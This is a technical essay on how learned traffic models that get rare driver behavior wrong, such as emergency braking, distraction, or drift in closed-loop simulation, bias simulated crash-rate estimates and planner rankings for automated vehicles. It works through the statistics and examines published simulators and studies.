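Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) report less encouraging results in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*. In their theoretical analysis of one diffusion model with heavy-tailed noise and one with normal noise, the heavy-tailed model starts closer to the right distribution, but its training error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, which may cancel the advantage. In experiments with 150 variables and up to 25,000 training samples, neither of two heavy-tailed models consistently beat those with normal noise. As a control, they switched off the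 learned network and sampled from what was left. On the synthetic data, one of the heavy-tailed models had almost the same tail score with and without its network, so the score came almost entirely from the noise its designers had chosen rather than from what the model had learned. On wildfire sizes, a single variable with the same amount of data, both heavy-tailed models did learn something about the tail. A large part of the problem may therefore be the combination of many variables and few samples, which traffic models also have.

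Cherkaoui and colleagues also trained the models on images in which some classes were up to ten times rarer than others. A standard diffusion model produced recognizable images of the rare classes at 56% of their real frequency, and the two heavy-tailed models produced them at 11% and 6%. This test may be more like much of what goes wrong on the road. Driving the wrong way up a ramp, for example, is a different kind of behavior from ordinary driving rather than an extreme value of an ordinary quantity, so a heavier tail on speed or acceleration will not produce it. None of the experiments described above used driving data.

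### When the behavior has a physical limit

Jaini and colleagues count any distribution with an upper limit as light-tailed. Braking has a limit of about 10 m/s², so their theorem does not rule out a Lipschitz map that reproduces the distribution of braking exactly. The question is then how steep the map has to be between ordinary braking and the physical limit. In the power-law example from the first section, 1% of braking events exceed 3 m/s².

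| Braking level | Share of events above it | Normal noise value with the same share above it | Average slope from the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.3 (from zero) |
| 6 m/s² | 1 in 800 | 3.02 | 4.3 |
| 9 m/s² | 1 in 2,700 | 3.37 | 8.6 |

The error in the tail comes from a shortage of data rather than from the theorem. A neural network can easily produce a slope of 8.6, but it has to learn to steepen from the few events above 3 m/s². Outside the range of their training data, many common networks continue in a straight line, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues note that each spline layer in a leading type of flow is linear outside a fixed interval. If the map continues at a slope of 1.3, the result is the normal tail from the first section, which makes braking beyond 6 m/s² more than 700 times too rare.

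Some experiments also suggest that accuracy over a finite range matters more than the formal class of the tail. Hickling and Prangle prove that an earlier method, COMET flows, cannot produce a true power-law tail. Yet on very heavy-tailed data with five variables, it had a loss of 2.35, against 2.34 for the best method. Models with normal noise did better than the heavy-tailed ones in the synthetic tests by Cherkaoui and colleagues, even at the level that only one value in 10,000 exceeds. A tail ratio measured at several thresholds up to the physical limit is therefore more informative about a braking model than a proof about the model's behavior at infinity.

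A heavy tail without a cutoff would be wrong for braking. With the power law in the table, 73% of the events above 9 m/s² would also be above 10, where tires lose their grip. The theorem matters more for quantities without a natural limit, such as a driver's reaction time. A driver who has fallen asleep may not react for ten seconds, or at all.

### Small errors that build up in simulation

The errors described so far mostly make rare behavior too rare. Closed-loop simulation can make it too common, because each step starts from the model's own output, so small errors can add up and lead a simulated car into situations that are rare in the recordings.

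Suppose a real driver's sideways offset from the middle of the lane changes randomly by about 2 cm (one standard deviation) every tenth of a second, and the driver corrects 5% of the existing offset each time. The offset then has a standard deviation of 6.4 cm, and the car practically never strays by a meter. Now suppose a model has learned a correction of only 0.1%. Its prediction for the next step typically differs from the correct prediction by 3 mm, which is small beside the random 2 cm, and its log-likelihood is lower by about 0.01 per step. But in a long simulation the standard deviation of the offset grows to 45 cm, and the car is more than a meter from the middle of its lane 2.5% of the time. A short test would miss this, because after eight seconds, the length of a run in the Sim Agents contest, the standard deviation has reached only 18 cm.

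Recorded drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of a driver recovering from a large offset. This shortage leads models to produce too many crashes, whereas the similar shortage of emergency braking examples leads to too few. The simulators that Wang and colleagues compared all produced too many crashes, as did the network behind Yan and colleagues' NeuralNDE before its correction.

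Unlikely tokens add to the problem. At a busy junction, 50 road users each making ten decisions a second make 500 decisions a second in total. If the network assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to absurd movements at each decision, one occurs every 200 seconds on average. Developers therefore have good reason to discard improbable tokens, but doing so also removes real movements that are equally improbable. Similarly, training the model to avoid collisions suppresses realistic crashes along with the artificial ones.

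A simulator can therefore have too many cars drifting into each other and too few drivers making emergency stops, and the two errors may cancel out in its total crash rate.

### Causes that the recordings do not show

Traffic recordings usually contain positions, speeds and directions, but they seldom show that a driver was asleep, drunk or looking at a phone. A driver who has just looked down may follow the car ahead much as an attentive driver would, until that car brakes.

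A model can, in principle, reproduce the effects of a cause it never observes. If 1% of drivers are looking away when the car in front brakes, a correct model gives a 1% chance that the driver behind does not react at first. Once that driver has failed to react for a second, the model should give a much higher chance that they will continue not to react, because they are probably distracted. But to learn this, the model needs recordings in which a driver was distracted when the car in front braked.

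Such recordings are much rarer than recordings of either event alone. Suppose the driver in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the driver behind is independently looking away in one out of 100. The two coincide once in 100,000 encounters, so a modeler needs about 10 million encounters to see 100 such cases. If the recordings also showed where drivers were looking, 100,000 encounters would contain about 1,000 glances away from the road and 100 hard stops. A driver can't respond to brake lights before looking up, so the length of the glances and the severity of the stops would be nearly enough to work out what happens when they coincide. Crash-causation models use this kind of reasoning.

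The calculation assumes that looking away and hard braking are independent, which is doubtful. Drivers partly choose when to look away, and many do it when the road ahead seems calm. The two may therefore coincide less often than once in 100,000 encounters. They may also coincide more often, if a queue of traffic bores drivers and also causes sudden stops. It can't be determined from trajectories alone which effect is larger.

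A hidden cause can also change after the recordings end. If twice as many drivers start using their phones at the wheel, the rate of late reactions will rise, but a model of positions and speeds has no parameter for phone use that its developers could update. They would have to record enough new traffic to observe the late reactions directly.

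## How an error in the tail changes the estimated failure rate

The true failure rate R is the sum of f(b) × q(b) over all behaviors b, where f(b) is how often people really behave that way and q(b) is the chance that the agent under test then fails. A simulation uses the model's frequency m(b) in place of f(b), so its estimate is R_model = Σ m(b) × q(b). Assume for now that every behavior in the model also occurs in reality. Multiplying and dividing each term by f(b), then dividing the sum by R, gives

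R_model / R = Σ [f(b) × q(b) / R] × [m(b) / f(b)]

The first bracket is the share of real failures that follow from behavior b, and these shares add up to 1. The estimated rate divided by the true rate is therefore the average, over real failures, of the behavior's modeled frequency divided by its true frequency. In the car-following example from the first section, 98% of crashes follow from braking at the limit of the tires. If such braking is a tenth as frequent in the model as in reality, and the model is right about everything else, the ratio is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.12. The estimated rate is then less than an eighth of the true rate, although the model is wrong about only 20 braking events in half a million.

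In a step-by-step simulation, a behavior is a whole trajectory. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the trajectory's probability as the probability of the starting scene times the probability of each later action given the scene at that moment. Errors in the steps therefore multiply. If an emergency stop lasts two seconds, or 20 steps, and at each step the model makes continued braking 20% less likely than it really is, the whole stop is too rare in the model by a factor of 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87.

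### Why more simulation leaves the error in place

More runs, with or without importance sampling, only bring the estimate closer to R_model. The importance weights correct for the change in the sampling distribution, but neither method uses the true frequency f(b). Liu and colleagues call their importance-sampling estimate unbiased, which is true for the modeled traffic. They also warn that dangerous events in that traffic may not occur at their real rate, and they adjust the model to crash statistics before testing.

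The error can also misdirect the search. Liu and colleagues multiply the model's probability of each maneuver by a nearby vehicle by the estimated chance that the maneuver causes a crash. They rank the maneuvers by this product and make the high-ranking ones more common. A maneuver that the model makes 100 times too rare gets a hundredth of the priority it should, and one with a modeled probability of zero never appears.

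Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of a simulated estimate into two parts. With θ for the parameters that someone has fitted to recorded data,

Var(estimate) = Var(E[estimate | θ]) + E[Var(estimate | θ)]

The first part comes from the limited recordings used to estimate θ, and the second comes from the limited number of simulation runs, so adding runs reduces only the second.

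They tested how much this matters on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 5, which is about 0.29 in a million. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 values and then ran an efficient simulation. Nominal 95% confidence intervals that allowed only for simulation error contained the true answer 2%, 6% and 19% of the time, respectively. With 100 values, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. If it is 7% too large, the estimated probability is too high by a factor of about five, and if it is 7% too small, the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly eight.

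Intervals that also allowed for error in θ contained the true probability 94% to 95% of the time. The researchers built them by generating many plausible values of θ and reweighting the existing runs for each, which required no new simulation. With 100 values, the width of the intervals was 46 times the true probability. They also applied the method to cases where another car cuts in front of an automated car, using 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 m/s. There, the upper bound on the crash probability was roughly 1.5 times the bound that allowed only for simulation error.

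That 1.5 probably understates the possible error. The method assumes that the fitted family of distributions contains the true one, and for the lane changes the researchers chose exponential distributions for the inverse of the gap and the inverse of the time-to-collision. The interval accounts for error in the parameters of those distributions, but not for a tail of a different shape. If the true tail does have a different shape, more recordings would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

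### Two distributions with the same variance

Suppose a deviation in a driver's behavior really follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, but the model is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. An agent fails whenever the deviation, in either direction, is larger than the agent can handle.

| Deviation at which the agent fails | True probability (Student's t) | Modeled probability (normal) | Estimate too low by a factor of |
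|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.9% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.2% | 0.27% | 4.3 |
| 4 standard deviations | 3,600 in a million | 63 in a million | 56 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1,300 in a million | 0.57 in a million | 2,300 |

The bias grows as the agent improves. If engineers raise the deviation that the agent can handle from three to five standard deviations, its true failure rate falls by a factor of 9, while the simulated rate falls by a factor of 4,700.

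A model can be far closer to reality than this and still have the same problem. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a fraction ε of the probability from the center out to r contributes ε × r² to the squared distance, so a total distance of δ allows a fraction δ²/r² to move. If δ is a hundredth of a standard deviation, that fraction is 4 in a million at five standard deviations, about 14 times the probability that the normal distribution has beyond that point. At six standard deviations, it is nearly 3 in a million, about 2,800 times the normal probability.

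Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a normal model, the worst case within a fixed distance δ falls no faster than δ²/r² as the failure region moves outward. They also provide an importance-sampling method for computing this worst case when the failure region is convex. A developer could report the worst case as an upper bound instead of giving a single estimate. But far out in the tail, the bound is roughly proportional to δ², and ordinary recordings provide little basis for choosing δ.

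### What happens when the recordings cut off the tail

Recorded data stop at the largest value in the record. Huang, Lam and Liu (2023), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, worked out when this makes an estimated failure probability badly wrong. They consider n independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution and mean μ, and a failure that occurs when their sum exceeds a high level γ. Let p be the true probability of failure, and let p_u be the probability of failure when the input distribution is cut off above u and the rest is rescaled to have total probability 1.

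Their first result covers heavy-tailed inputs, for which P(X > x) = L(x) × x^(−α), where α is greater than 2 and L(x) changes more slowly than any power of x. Write d = γ − nμ for the distance from the average sum to the failure level, and let d grow faster than √(n log n). If the cut-off is no higher than μ plus a constant times d/√(log n), then

p_u − p = −p × (1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. The estimate loses almost the whole probability. A companion theorem gives the remedy: the loss becomes negligible if u grows faster than d^β for some β greater than 1.

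For light-tailed inputs, let the failure level be γ = bn, with b greater than μ. Under a few technical conditions,

p_u − p = o(p)

as long as n/exp(θ′u) goes to zero for a suitable positive constant θ′. So a cut-off that grows like c × log n, with c large enough, makes the relative error vanish. For exponential inputs c has to exceed b, and for normal inputs any positive c will do.

The difference comes from how the sum gets large. With 100 independent standard normal inputs and failure defined as a sum above 42, the failure probability is about 13 in a million. When the sum exceeds 42, the inputs are on average about 0.4 higher than usual, and hardly any of them is extreme. The largest of 10,000 recorded values of an input is typically about 3.8, and cutting off each input's distribution at that value removes only about 3% of the failure probability.

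If 100 inputs follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the failure level is 200, the failure probability is almost the same, about 14 in a million, but nearly all of it comes from cases in which a single input is close to 200 or above. The largest of 10,000 recorded values is typically about 25. If the distribution is cut off there, a failure would require at least eight inputs near that maximum at once, so the estimated probability is practically zero.

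Huang, Lam and Liu use this to give a rough guide to how much data is needed, which they describe as intuitive rather than fully rigorous. For 50 inputs and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, their formulas give about 700 recorded values if the inputs are exponentially distributed. If the inputs follow a power law, the number of recorded values has to be larger than the number of inputs divided by the failure probability, which is 5 million.

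Their experiments agree with the guide. With ten inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, 1,000 recorded values gave estimates scattered around the true probability when the inputs had light tails. With power-law inputs, the estimates were far too low at 1,000 values and still too low at 100,000. They began to reach the true probability only at a million values, which is n/p in this case. With 100 inputs and a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, even 100 million values were too few for the heavier power laws, and more than three quarters of the estimates missed nearly all of the probability. Log-normal inputs, whose tails are lighter than those of any power law, also led to severe underestimates.

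### Whether the data can reveal the error

An estimate that is too low does less harm if its confidence interval is wide enough to include the truth. Huang, Lam and Liu tested the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the recorded values, with replacement, and repeats the estimate for each. With normally distributed inputs and a failure probability near 1 in 100,000, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 recorded values. Those intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability itself, which clearly showed that the estimate was unreliable. With inputs from a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the intervals usually missed the truth until there were about 10 million values. Resampling can't produce a value larger than the largest in the record, so the intervals were too low and too narrow, and their width gave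 no sign that the estimate was unreliable.

They then replaced the upper end of each resampled data set with a generalized Pareto distribution, the form that extreme value theory fits to values above a high threshold. The true failure probability in this test was 0.057 in a million. Coverage improved but depended heavily on the threshold. When they fitted the distribution to the top 5% of values by maximum likelihood, the intervals contained the true probability in about 90% of cases with 10,000 values, 27% with 100,000 and none with a million. The top 5% of a Student's t distribution follows the generalized Pareto form only approximately, so more data narrowed the interval around an estimate based on a slightly wrong tail. With the top 0.5% and a million values, the intervals contained the true probability in 29 of 30 repetitions (97%). At that threshold, the intervals were about 2.5 times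 as wide as the probability with a million values and about 1,000 times as wide with 10,000.

A less demanding use of the same theory is to check only whether the tail is heavy. The theory's shape parameter distinguishes bounded, exponential and heavy tails. With 10,000 values, one standard estimator of this parameter correctly identified the heavy-tailed inputs in all of the researchers' tests, but it could not reliably determine which of two heavy tails was heavier. Huang, Lam and Liu recommend running such a check first and, if the tail is heavy, either collecting well over n/p values or treating the estimated failure rate as possibly far too low.

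### Which case driving failures resemble

In Zhao and colleagues' car-following model, the car in front makes a long series of small, normally distributed changes in acceleration, and a crash requires many of them to be in the same direction. If real traffic worked like this, recordings of ordinary driving would be nearly enough to estimate the crash rate. But a real emergency stop usually has one cause, such as a child running into the road, that lasts through every time step of the stop. If each cause counts as one deviation, the crash results from one large deviation, or from two at once if the driver behind is looking at a phone. Cutting off the tail then removes most of the crash probability.

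Measurements of acceleration mostly show heavy tails. Chen and colleagues fitted a shifted power law, with a tail exponent of 1/|k|, to the difference between actual and predicted acceleration. For acceleration along the lane at six German highway sites, their fitted values of k give exponents between 1.7 and 4.7, and similar exponents caused the worst underestimates in the experiments on power-law inputs. At one intersection, however, the exponent is about 67, so the tail is almost exponential over any realistic range. Tire grip limits how hard any car can brake, so in practice it matters most whether the recordings contain braking hard enough to make the agent fail.

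Chen and colleagues also used both distributions in a closed-loop simulation of highway traffic. The simulation produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles with normal deviations and 3.1 crashes per million miles with the power law. The two runs differ in variance as well as in the shape of the tail, because a power law with an exponent below 2, as at one of the six sites, has infinite variance.

Some evidence suggests that errors in the tail may have little effect on the estimate. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If a model reproduces the circumstances of those crashes at the right frequency, their ratio in the bias formula is 1. The estimated crash rate would then be at least 90% of the true rate, even if the model had no tail.

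This reassurance weakens as the agent improves. Suppose that, per million miles, an agent has nine crashes in ordinary traffic and one caused by extreme behavior, which the model makes 100 times too rare. The estimate is 9.01 instead of 10, an error of 10%. Engineers then eliminate 99% of the crashes in ordinary traffic, where they have plenty of examples to learn from. The true rate is now 1.09 and the estimate is 0.10, which is 11 times too low. For an agent that is nearly safe enough to release, the case of one or two large deviations is therefore more plausible.

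### When the more dangerous agent looks safer

Developers often use simulation to compare two agents, or two versions of one agent. The bias cancels out of the comparison if both agents fail in the same situations. Otherwise, the average in the bias formula is taken over different failures for each agent, and the simulated ranking can be the reverse of the true one.

Suppose moderately dangerous behavior occurs 10 times per million miles, both in reality and in the model. Extreme behavior occurs 4 times per million miles in reality but only 0.04 times in the model. Agent A fails in 20% of the moderate cases and in none of the extreme ones. Agent B fails in 1% of the moderate cases and in all of the extreme ones.

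| | True failures per million miles | Modeled failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 × 0.20 = 2 | 10 × 0.20 = 2 |
| Agent B | 10 × 0.01 + 4 × 1 = 4.1 | 10 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.14 |

In the simulation, B looks about 14 times safer than A, but it is actually about twice as dangerous. B looks safer whenever the model's rate of extreme behavior is below 1.9 per million miles, so underestimating that rate by a little more than a factor of two, rather than a hundredfold, is enough to reverse the ranking.

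In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) show that changing only the surrounding traffic can change the ranking of real planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed. They tested the same planners first among cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, then among cars driven by a learned diffusion model. In a set of hard scenes, PDM-Hybrid fell from first place to third, and its score dropped from 76 to 67 out of 100. PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, rose from fifth to second, and its score increased from 60 to 73. In randomly chosen scenes, the top two planners kept their places.

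The scores combine collisions with comfort and progress, so they are not failure rates. Nobody has checked the tail of either traffic model, and planners trained on recordings similar to those behind the learned traffic may score better in it. The experiment still shows that the ranking of planners can depend on the traffic model, and that scores in hard scenes are more sensitive to it.

### When the estimate is too high

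The bias formula so far assumes that every modeled behavior really occurs. If some do not, the ratio gains a second term:

R_model / R = (average of m(b)/f(b) over real failures) + U/R

Here U is the simulated rate of failures that follow from behavior that never happens on the road, such as collisions caused by small errors that build up in closed-loop simulation. The first term can also exceed 1. In the test with 100 normal values, a standard deviation that is 7% too large makes the estimate about five times the true rate, while one that is 7% too small lowers the estimate, which can't fall below zero. The average of the two estimates is about 2.7 times the true rate, so even a model of the right form tends to overestimate on average when it is fitted to little data.

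In two studies, changing only the traffic model changed a planner's collision rate by a factor of three to six. Peng and colleagues ran one planner among several kinds of simulated traffic. It collided in 1.5% of cases with their own learned traffic, 2.3% with rule-based traffic and 8.9% with a learned model whose vehicles did not react to it. In *AutoWorld* (2026), a rule-based planner had a collision rate of 34.5% among vehicles from an earlier simulator called Nexus and 10.5% among those from the new simulator. Peng and colleagues measured 1.75% with Nexus traffic and a different planner, so rates from different set-ups are not comparable.

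Failures caused by unrealistic behavior in the traffic model can make an improvement to the agent look smaller than it is. If an agent's true failure rate is 10 per million miles and unrealistic behavior adds 5, the estimate is 15. If engineers then cut the true rate to 1 and unrealistic behavior still adds 5, the estimate falls only to 6, so a tenfold improvement looks like a 2.5-fold one. Engineers may also spend effort making the agent handle driver behavior that does not occur on real roads.

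A model can produce too many unreal collisions and still lack real extreme behavior, so it does not necessarily overestimate risk. If unreal behavior adds one failure per million miles to both agents in the ranking example, A's estimate is 3 instead of 2, and B's is 1.14 instead of 4.1. The simulation still greatly underestimates B's failure rate and wrongly ranks A as more dangerous than B.

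## Whether simulated traffic crashes as often as real traffic

A direct way to check a behavior model is to simulate traffic with only simulated people, leaving out the agent under test, and compare the simulated crash rate with the real one. If researchers adjusted the model until the two rates matched, the match is fitted and shows only that the adjustment worked. If they fitted the model to other data, such as accelerations, a matching crash rate is a prediction and is evidence that the model reproduces rare behavior, although two errors may have canceled out.

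### A fitted match at a Michigan roundabout

NeuralNDE, which Yan and colleagues published in 2023, was by their account the first simulator to match real crash statistics. It models a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. A neural network uses the last two seconds of motion to predict a normal distribution for each vehicle's next position. The simulator draws each position from its distribution, advances the clock by 0.4 seconds and repeats.

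In about 15,000 simulated hours, the vehicles had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km. The real figure is 1.21. (This equals 195 crashes per million miles, about 100 times the US average, but the distance covers only the roundabout, where paths cross and merge.)

Vehicles driven by the network alone crash far too often, so Yan and colleagues added a component they call the conflict critic. At each step, the critic checks whether any vehicles' next positions would overlap. If so, it allows the crash with a set probability. If it doesn't allow the crash, a second network moves the vehicles to nearby safe positions, imitating a rule that pushes them apart like a repulsive force.

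Yan and colleagues tune the acceptance probabilities in two stages. The first uses a single probability for all crashes and updates it after each round of simulation:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If the simulation has 6.05 crashes per 10,000 km with an acceptance probability of 1%, the next value is 1% × 1.21/6.05, or 0.2%. The second stage gives each type of crash its own acceptance probability, which is the common probability times the type's share of real crashes, divided by its share of simulated crashes. If sideswipes make up 40% of real crashes but 20% of simulated ones, their acceptance probability doubles.

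The simulated crash rate and crash types therefore match the real ones because the model was tuned to match them. The value of 1.25 is close to 1.21 because the updates converged, and a much worse network would have come just as close. Without the tuning, the crash rate is wrong by several orders of magnitude, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### What the tuning left free

Yan and colleagues also compared quantities they had not tuned, including crash severity, which they estimated from each vehicle's change in speed on impact. The critic treats all crashes of one type alike, so it does not control severity within a type. The simulated severities were close to those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

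The near-miss comparison is a fairer test than the crash rate. Over 100 simulated hours, Yan and colleagues recorded distances between vehicles when they were below 10 meters, and the post-encroachment time (PET) in squares of 1.3 by 1.3 meters. Both distributions closely matched the real ones. The critic does affect near misses, because every crash it rejects becomes one. With an acceptance probability of 1 in 1,000, the simulation would produce 999 last-moment escapes for every crash. The calibration doesn't ensure that this ratio matches real traffic, so the smallest distances and PETs are the most informative part of the comparison.

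The 10-meter limit is generous. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes or waiting in a queue are closer than that, so the distance comparison consists mostly of ordinary traffic. Yan and colleagues summarized the agreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a similar measure, which hardly respond to errors in the tail. They also ran the comparison at the roundabout that supplied the training data. For a second roundabout, in Germany, they checked only normal driving. For a small road network, they took their reference data from SUMO, a widely used simulator whose drivers follow fixed rules, rather than from real traffic.

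A simulator can also match the crash rate of human drivers but give the wrong rate for an automated car in the same traffic. Suppose that all real crashes of one type happen because a driver fails to yield, and that an automated car would avoid them all by braking early. Suppose also that 99% of the crashes of this type that the network proposes happen because a car drifts off its path for no reason, and that no one can avoid these. The critic reduces both kinds by the same factor, so the total is right for human drivers. The automated car's true rate for this crash type is zero, but its simulated rate is 99% of the human rate. Yan and colleagues raise a separate concern, that people may drive differently around automated vehicles.

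### An automated car in calibrated traffic

Several of the same researchers have since extended this work from human drivers to an automated car. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that adds dangerous events to otherwise normal traffic. Each event has a trigger, a behavior and a probability. For example, a rear-end event might become possible when a driver is within 20 meters of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s more slowly. The researchers set the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash data, then make dangerous events more frequent during testing and correct for this in the estimate.

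They tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving program, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. They gave it perfect information about its surroundings to test only its planning. They estimated a rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate of 1.86 per million miles that they use for human drivers.

Nobody tuned the simulator to Autoware's own crashes, so this number is a prediction. Sun and colleagues do not compare it with real driving, although a rate this high would take unusually little driving to check. The predicted rate is one crash every 240 miles, and a car that crashes that often has less than a 2% chance of covering 1,000 miles without a crash. A safety driver would prevent most of the crashes, so the testers would have to judge which interventions had been necessary, but even a rough count could reveal a tenfold error.

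Such a check is useful because collision probabilities taken from human drivers may not apply to automated cars. In one simulated crash that Sun and colleagues describe, another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car, which brakes to a stop and then pulls away so slowly that the car behind hits it. A car that often stops abruptly sets off the rear-end trigger far more often than a human driver does. If the probability of a collision per trigger comes from crashes among human drivers, the estimate assumes that people are no more careful behind a hesitant automated car than behind any other car. Drivers who have noticed the hesitation may leave more room, which would make the estimate too high.

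### Collision rates of current simulated agents

Most recent simulators learned from large sets of recordings and are not calibrated against crash data. Wang and colleagues ran four of them, GUMP, SMART, CAT-K and R1Sim, for eight seconds from recorded starting scenes and counted collisions among moving road users. GUMP and SMART learn by imitating recorded movements. CAT-K trains a simulator like SMART further on its own closed-loop runs, and R1Sim does so with rewards. Wang and colleagues' own addition, CRAFT, scores possible next movements and makes implausible ones less likely.

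| Source of the traffic | Moving road users in a collision | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 2.60% | 11.9% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% |

These rates far exceed those of real traffic. A car at 10 m/s covers about a twentieth of a mile in eight seconds, so SMART's 3.13% corresponds to roughly 0.6 collisions per mile. That is nearly 200,000 times the average American vehicle's rate of police-reported crashes. Accounting for unreported crashes and slower traffic would change this factor, but the simulated rate would still be far higher.

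By the same calculation, the 0.56% for replayed recordings works out to a collision every nine miles, so nearly all of these collisions must be labeling errors like those Cornelisse found, even though Wang and colleagues left out stationary vehicles to reduce such errors. In a simulator with the true crash rate, about one moving vehicle in six million would collide during an eight-second run. The errors in the recordings are some 34,000 times as frequent as these crashes would be. Comparing a simulator with replayed recordings can therefore show that it crashes far too often, but not that it crashes at the right rate.

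Part of the excess may come from gaps in the recordings. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle outside the recording vehicle's view. In the data, the car seems to stop for no reason, and a model that learns from many such cases will produce stops without a cause. They also found that abnormal behavior in CAT-K became more frequent as a run went on, so a collision rate per mile depends on how long the simulation lasts. Adding CRAFT to CAT-K reduced the share of scenes with a collision by 31%, to about twice the share in the recordings. The standard Sim Agents score gives developers little incentive to reduce collisions further, because it fell in these tests and fell slightly when Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded a simulator for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

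*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) compares three simulators over longer runs. SUMO and the learned simulator SMART had low collision rates, while TrafficBots v1.5, also learned, had a much higher one. The benchmark counts a lower rate as better, which is sensible while learned simulators crash thousands of times more often than real traffic. But like the collision term in the Sim Agents score, this favors a simulator in which nobody ever crashes.

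### A heavy-tailed model without crash data

To predict crashes, Chen and colleagues fitted their shifted power law to accelerations alone, then counted the crashes that followed, with no correction afterwards. To find the scale a and the tail parameter k, they took logarithms of the power law, which gives a straight line, log(1 + x/a) = k log P. P is the share of recorded accelerations that differ from the network's prediction by more than x predicted standard deviations.

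The data on human drivers come from drone recordings. The highD set covers 16.5 hours of traffic at six sites on German highways, and CitySim covers two American intersections and a Chinese freeway. The data on automated vehicles include recordings from Waymo and from Argoverse 2, a similar public data set. Most of the other automated-vehicle sets cover ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance, such as Toyota Corollas in Florida.

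The power law's tail ratio at five predicted standard deviations averaged 0.88, but for sideways acceleration it was 0.17 at one intersection and 1.86 at the other. The power law therefore made extreme values about six times too common at the first intersection and about half as common as they should be at the second. It was still far more accurate than the normal distribution, whose ratios ranged from about 5,300 to 527,000. Two other heavier-tailed distributions, the Laplace and Student's t, had average ratios between 3.5 and 27.

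In the crash test, the model drove every vehicle in steps of 0.2 seconds. The power law gave 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers, which Chen and colleagues compare with a real rate of about 2. For simulated automated vehicles it gave 1.3, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that these rates are statistically consistent with the real ones.

### How many crashes the comparison rests on

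The number of simulated crashes can be worked out from the published test statistics. For a simulated rate r, a real rate r₀ and a distance of m million miles, with both rates per million miles, the test is in effect

z = (r − r₀) / √(r₀/m)

Solving for the distance gives m = r₀z²/(r − r₀)². For the run with normal deviations, r is 0, r₀ is 2 and the reported z is −8.40, so m is 35.3 million miles, which matches the stated distance. For human drivers under the power law, r is 3.1 and z is 0.88, so m is only 1.28 million miles, or four crashes at 3.1 per million miles.

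For automated vehicles, a z of 0.75 against the upper reference rate of 1.0 implies a distance of 6.25 million miles and about eight crashes. The distance agrees with the appendix, where Chen and colleagues write that a batch of simulations covers about 10 million kilometers, or 6.2 million miles.

| Simulated traffic | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Real rate used for comparison |
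|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, normal deviations | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.10 | About 2 |
| Human, power law | 1.3 (inferred) | 4 (inferred) | 3.1 | 0.9 to 8.0 | About 2 |
| Automated, power law | 6.2 (inferred) | 8 (inferred) | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The result for normal deviations is strong, because about 70 crashes should have occurred in 35.3 million miles and none did. The result for the power law is much weaker, because a simulation with no crashes in 1.28 million miles would have had a z of −1.6 and also passed the test. The four crashes that occurred show that the power law produces crashes at a roughly realistic rate, which is an improvement on normal deviations, but four is too few to distinguish a model with half the true rate from one with three times the true rate.

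Other claims depend on these few crashes. Chen and colleagues call the simulated rate for automated vehicles significantly lower than the rate for human drivers. If the two rates were equal, human drivers would have at least four of the 12 crashes about 13% of the time. Against the lower reference rate of 0.6, the z for automated vehicles is 2.3, which fails the test that Chen and colleagues use. They also report that 80% of crashes on the simulated highway were rear-end collisions, but 80% of four isn't a whole number, so that figure must either be rounded from three in four or include other runs.

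More simulation would settle most of this. A batch of 6.2 million miles took about four days on one workstation, so running the power law for human drivers over 35.3 million miles would take a little over three weeks. That would produce about 110 crashes, enough to estimate the model's crash rate to within about 20%.

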